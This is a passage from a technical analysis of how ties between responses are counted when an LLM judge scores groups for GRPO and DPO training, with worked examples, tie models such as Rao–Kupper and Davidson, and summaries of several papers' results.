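$$W+\tfrac12T=\tfrac12\,(W-L+G-1)$$

Yu's advantages and the wins-minus-losses scores of Liu and colleagues both use this form of half-counting. Pref-GRPO and ArenaRL use strict counting, which gives neither response any credit for a tie.

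A method can also drop ties and divide a response's wins by its wins plus losses. A response with one win and six ties then scores 1, higher than the 6/7 for a response with six wins and one loss. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) compares rules for counting ties on human votes about chatbots and finds that dropping ties gives optimistic estimates of the gap between two chatbots. If one chatbot has 55 wins, 45 losses and 100 ties against another, its win rate is 55 per cent without the ties but 52.5 per cent if each tie counts as half a win.

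Another option is to require the judge to pick a winner. Methods that need a ranking can instead give tied responses the average of the places they share, or put them in random order. Averaged ranks exactly match win rates that count a tie as half a win if the responses fall into tiers, where responses in the same tier tie and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. But A may beat B even though both tie with C, and then no set of tiers fits the verdicts.

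### One decisive verdict and 27 ties

Suppose a judge compares all 28 pairs in a group of eight responses, prefers A to B, and declares the other 27 pairs ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A has one win and six ties, for a win rate of 4/7. B has a win rate of 3/7, and the other six responses have 1/2 each. The standard deviation of these win rates is 1/28, so z-scoring turns A's lead of 1/14 over the mean into an advantage of 2.

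| Rule | Z-scored advantages of A, B and the other six | Reward minus the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Half-counting | 2.00, −2.00, 0 | 0.071, −0.071, 0 |
| Strict counting | 2.65, −0.38, −0.38 | 0.125, −0.018, −0.018 |
| Ties dropped (1/2 if a response has only ties) | 2.00, −2.00, 0 | 0.50, −0.50, 0 |
| Averaged ranks | 2.00, −2.00, 0 | 0.50, −0.50, 0 |
| Ranks, ties broken at random | 1.53, −1.53, from 1.09 to −1.09 | 0.50, −0.50, from 0.36 to −0.36 |
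| Forced choice by coin toss (averages) | about 0.4, −0.4, 0 | 0.071, −0.071, 0 |

The one verdict that isn't a tie may be right, since a judge that notices only large differences might separate only the best response from the worst. But it may also be a mistake, and z-scoring would still turn it into a full-sized update, as it does with a stray loss when a policy beats its fixed references almost every time.

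Z-scoring also hides how much evidence there is. If A had beaten all seven others and B had lost to all seven, with ties among the remaining six, half-counting would again give 2, −2 and 0, although the judge would have returned 13 decisive verdicts instead of one. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.5 in that group and ±0.071 in the group with one decisive verdict. Leaving out the division therefore works well with half-counting. It doesn't help if the method drops ties or averages ranks, because these rules already spread the rewards over the full range from 0 to 1.

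Strict counting gives B, the only response that lost a comparison, the same advantage as the six responses that tied all of theirs, so training pushes all seven down equally.

Forced choice reduces the average influence of the one informative verdict, but adds noise from 27 random verdicts. Actual judges don't choose at random, and a slight bias, such as a preference for flattery, could decide those verdicts.

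Whether forcing a choice helps depends on how accurately the judge can pick the better answer in pairs it would have called ties. The matched pairs in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* suggest that it can do so fairly well. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) gives weaker support. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of chatbot answers to single questions and called only 4.25 per cent of the pairs ties. A method that compares answers by the facts they contain left more ties. Where people had a preference, GPT-4.1 agreed with them in 436 more cases than that method did, but it also picked the wrong side in 285 more. On balance, the additional decisive verdicts agreed with people about 60 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, but such verdicts deserve less weight than clear ones, and a hard win count weights them all equally.

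### What strict counting rewards

Let h be a response's half-counted win rate, w its strict win rate and t the share of its comparisons that end in a tie. Then

$$w=h-\tfrac12t$$

If every response in the group has the same number of ties, strict counting subtracts the same amount from each reward, so the advantages stay the same after z-scoring. Otherwise, strict counting favours responses with fewer ties.

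The group's mean strict win rate is one half minus half the group's share of ties, so it is no longer fixed at one half either. If the 4B judge's share of ties rose from 33.5 to 47.3 per cent during training, the mean would fall from 0.33 to 0.26, regardless of any change in the policy's quality.

The split that Gao and colleagues use for pairwise rewards shows what strict counting does to the expected update. The derivation that follows is original and applies their result to ties. Under strict counting, M(y, y′) is 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. The two parts are therefore

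$$S=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{decisive verdict}\\ 0 & \text{tie}\end{cases}\qquad A=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 & \text{win}\\ 0 & \text{tie}\\ -\tfrac12 & \text{loss}\end{cases}$$

The antisymmetric part A is half-counting minus one half. The symmetric part S pays both responses whenever the judge can tell them apart, whichever of them wins. Let D(y) be the probability of a decisive verdict between y and a fresh response from the policy, and let W(y) be, as before, the probability that y wins minus the probability that it loses. With Gao and colleagues' weights for GRPO without division by the standard deviation, the expected update is proportional to

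$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{W(y)}{2}+\frac{G-2}{G-1}\cdot\frac{D(y)}{2}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

Strict counting therefore also rewards a response for being distinguishable from the rest of the group. Half-counting does not, because its symmetric part is one half for every pair.

Counting by hand confirms the formula for a group of eight. A win adds 1/7 to a response's own win rate and 1/56 to the group's mean, so it raises the response's advantage by 7/56. A loss leaves the response's win rate unchanged but gives the opponent a win, which raises the mean by 1/56 and lowers the response's advantage by the same amount. A tie changes neither the win rate nor the mean. The formula gives 1 for a win and −1/7 for a loss, which is the same ratio of 7 to −1. In a group of two, the extra term is zero and the two rules agree.

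With strict counting, a response in a group of eight therefore gains on average from its decisive comparisons if it wins more than one in eight of them. Suppose a policy nearly always writes the same kind of plan for a day in Lisbon, and any two such plans tie. An unusual plan beats a standard one 20 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. If one of the eight plans is unusual, its average z-scored advantage is −2.13 with half-counting but 0.45 with strict counting, so strict counting makes the unusual plan more likely even though it loses four out of five comparisons.

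Let p be the share of unusual plans, and suppose two unusual plans also tie with each other. Without z-scoring, the expected gain per comparison, in units of 1/56, is (1 − p)(7 × 0.2 − 0.8) for an unusual plan and p(7 × 0.8 − 0.2) for a standard one. These are equal at p = 0.1, so training would settle at one unusual plan in ten rather than making every plan unusual. With half-counting, the unusual plans would disappear.

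Strict counting adds variety, which win rates alone don't reward, but it favours whatever makes the judge decisive, including flaws that make the judge decide against a response. The effect is small if the judge ties on 4 per cent of pairs, but can be large if the method also records a tie whenever a verdict flips with the order of the responses. Half-counting is the natural rule for flipped verdicts, because if the method treated the two orders as separate comparisons, each response would win one of the two, an average of half a win per comparison.

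### Models that predict ties

The Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, has dealt with this by counting a tie as half a win for each chatbot. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) compared that approach with two older models that include ties. Both models use π = eˢ, where s is a competitor's strength, and a parameter ν that sets how common ties are.

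Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold η = ln ν:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\nu\pi_j},\qquad P(i\sim j)=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\nu\pi_j)(\nu\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

This model fits a judge that prefers A to B but ties both with C, because the gap between A and B can exceed the threshold while the two smaller gaps don't.

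Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}},\qquad P(i\sim j)=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

Two equal competitors tie 20 per cent of the time in both Rao and Kupper's model with ν = 1.5 and Davidson's with ν = 0.5. If the competitors' strengths differ by 2, the chance of a tie is 8.6 per cent in Rao and Kupper's model and 13.9 per cent in Davidson's.

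At the best fit of Davidson's model, each response's expected wins plus half its expected ties equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties. In a full round robin, the fitted strengths therefore rank the responses in the same order as win rates that count a tie as half a win.

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 versions of these models to 1,374,996 votes on 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4 per cent of the votes. They found that a single tie parameter for all pairs was not enough. Their extension lets the threshold vary from pair to pair and calculates it from a small set of numbers for each chatbot, called tie factors. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties between two chatbots. Its last two columns aren't comparable with each other, because the held-out data contain only a tenth of the votes.

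| Model | Parameters | Error on all votes | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, one tie parameter | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Rao–Kupper, 10 tie factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Rao–Kupper, 20 tie factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 130 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| Davidson, 10 tie factors | 1,419 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Davidson, 20 tie factors | 2,709 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

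The paper claims that the extension reduces errors on ties by two orders of magnitude, but this figure refers to each chatbot's overall share of ties in the data used for fitting. For individual pairs, the error falls by a factor of about six on the same data. On held-out votes, using ten factors halves the error for individual pairs, while using twenty barely reduces it, which is a clear case of overfitting. The treatment of ties also affected the chatbots' ranking less than another extension, which models correlations between their performances.

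A training group of eight responses has 28 verdicts, far too few to estimate separate thresholds. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use Rao and Kupper's model with a single ν and add a prior that keeps the strengths of unbeaten and winless responses finite. They then subtract a penalty for length. Finally, they compare each response's reward with the average of the others, without dividing by the standard deviation.

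In the example with 27 ties, a tie model alone doesn't shrink the update. A and B get opposite strengths and the other six get zero, so z-scoring would again give 2, −2 and 0. With ν = 2 and no prior or length penalty, the fitted strengths of A and B are 0.21 and −0.21. Comparing each with the average of the others gives advantages of 0.24 and −0.24, which stay small because they aren't divided by the standard deviation. The published experiments include no run with another tie rule, so they don't show how much the tie rule matters in practice.

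### Close competitors or easy prompts

Both tie models assume that ties become more likely as two competitors get closer in strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question this for votes on chatbots. They went through three sets of votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. Skipping the update after ties made the predictions 0.5 to 3 per cent more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict ties. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

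Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' own ratings hardly mattered, though the tenth of pairings with the widest gap produced slightly fewer ties.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports a much stronger link between ties and how closely matched two chatbots are. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the correlation between the share of ties and the gap in preference was −0.575. The median share of ties was 11.4 per cent overall and 21.1 per cent for closely matched pairs. Both the weaker and the stronger link can be real, because averaging hundreds of votes per pair can reveal a pattern that is faint in single votes. The share of ties is also far higher in Tang and colleagues' data,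 at 30 to 40 per cent, so the two papers may not count the same votes as ties.

Tang and colleagues' result is a reason to ignore ties when rating chatbots, but not when computing rewards within a training group. If two chatbots both know the capital of France, the tie is weak evidence that they are equally capable in general, but good evidence that these two answers are equally good, which is what a reward should reflect. Easy prompts create a different problem in training, because they may produce many groups like the one with 27 ties.

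### Training on tied pairs

In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) build ties into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no groups or advantages. Preference datasets often contain forced choices. In one of their examples, GPT-4 gives two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois the same score, 8.5, but the dataset labels one as preferred, so DPO trains the policy to favour it.

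DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Let μ measure how far training has done so, compared with a reference model. Guo and colleagues use Rao and Kupper's formulas with a threshold α, which gives one loss for pairs with a winner and another for tied pairs:

$$L_{\text{win}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu-\alpha)}},\qquad L_{\text{tie}}=-\log\frac{e^{2\alpha}-1}{(1+e^{\mu+\alpha})(1+e^{-\mu+\alpha})}$$

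For a pair with a winner, the threshold increases the gradient, which is about 24 per cent larger than DPO's at μ = 0 with their setting of α = 0.5. For a tied pair, the loss is lowest at μ = 0, where training has treated the two responses equally, so any difference in treatment is pushed back toward zero. Counting a tie as half a win in GRPO doesn't have this effect, because the tie adds nothing to the gap between the two rewards.

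They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs each. Between 0 and 30 per cent of the pairs were ties, meaning their GPT-4 scores were equal. The table shows the results on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
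| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

With Llama and 30 per cent ties, TODO scores slightly lower than DPO, although Guo and colleagues say it outperforms DPO on every training set. If TODO's main benefit came from handling ties, its lead should grow with the share of ties. With Mistral, the lead shrinks from 0.28 to 0.10 as that share rises, and the best score comes from data without ties. On that data, the two methods differ only in the threshold for pairs with a winner, so the threshold must account for the gain, unless it is due to chance.

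A test on human votes from Chatbot Arena is more encouraging. When ties went from none to 17 per cent of the training pairs, Mistral trained with TODO predicted people's preferences more accurately, rising from 76.80 to 78.47 per cent. With DPO, accuracy fell from 77.47 to 76.33 per cent. On MT-Bench, however, adding the ties raised both scores, DPO's from 5.50 to 5.71 and TODO's from 5.52 to 5.83, so most of TODO's gain there doesn't depend on treating the ties as ties.
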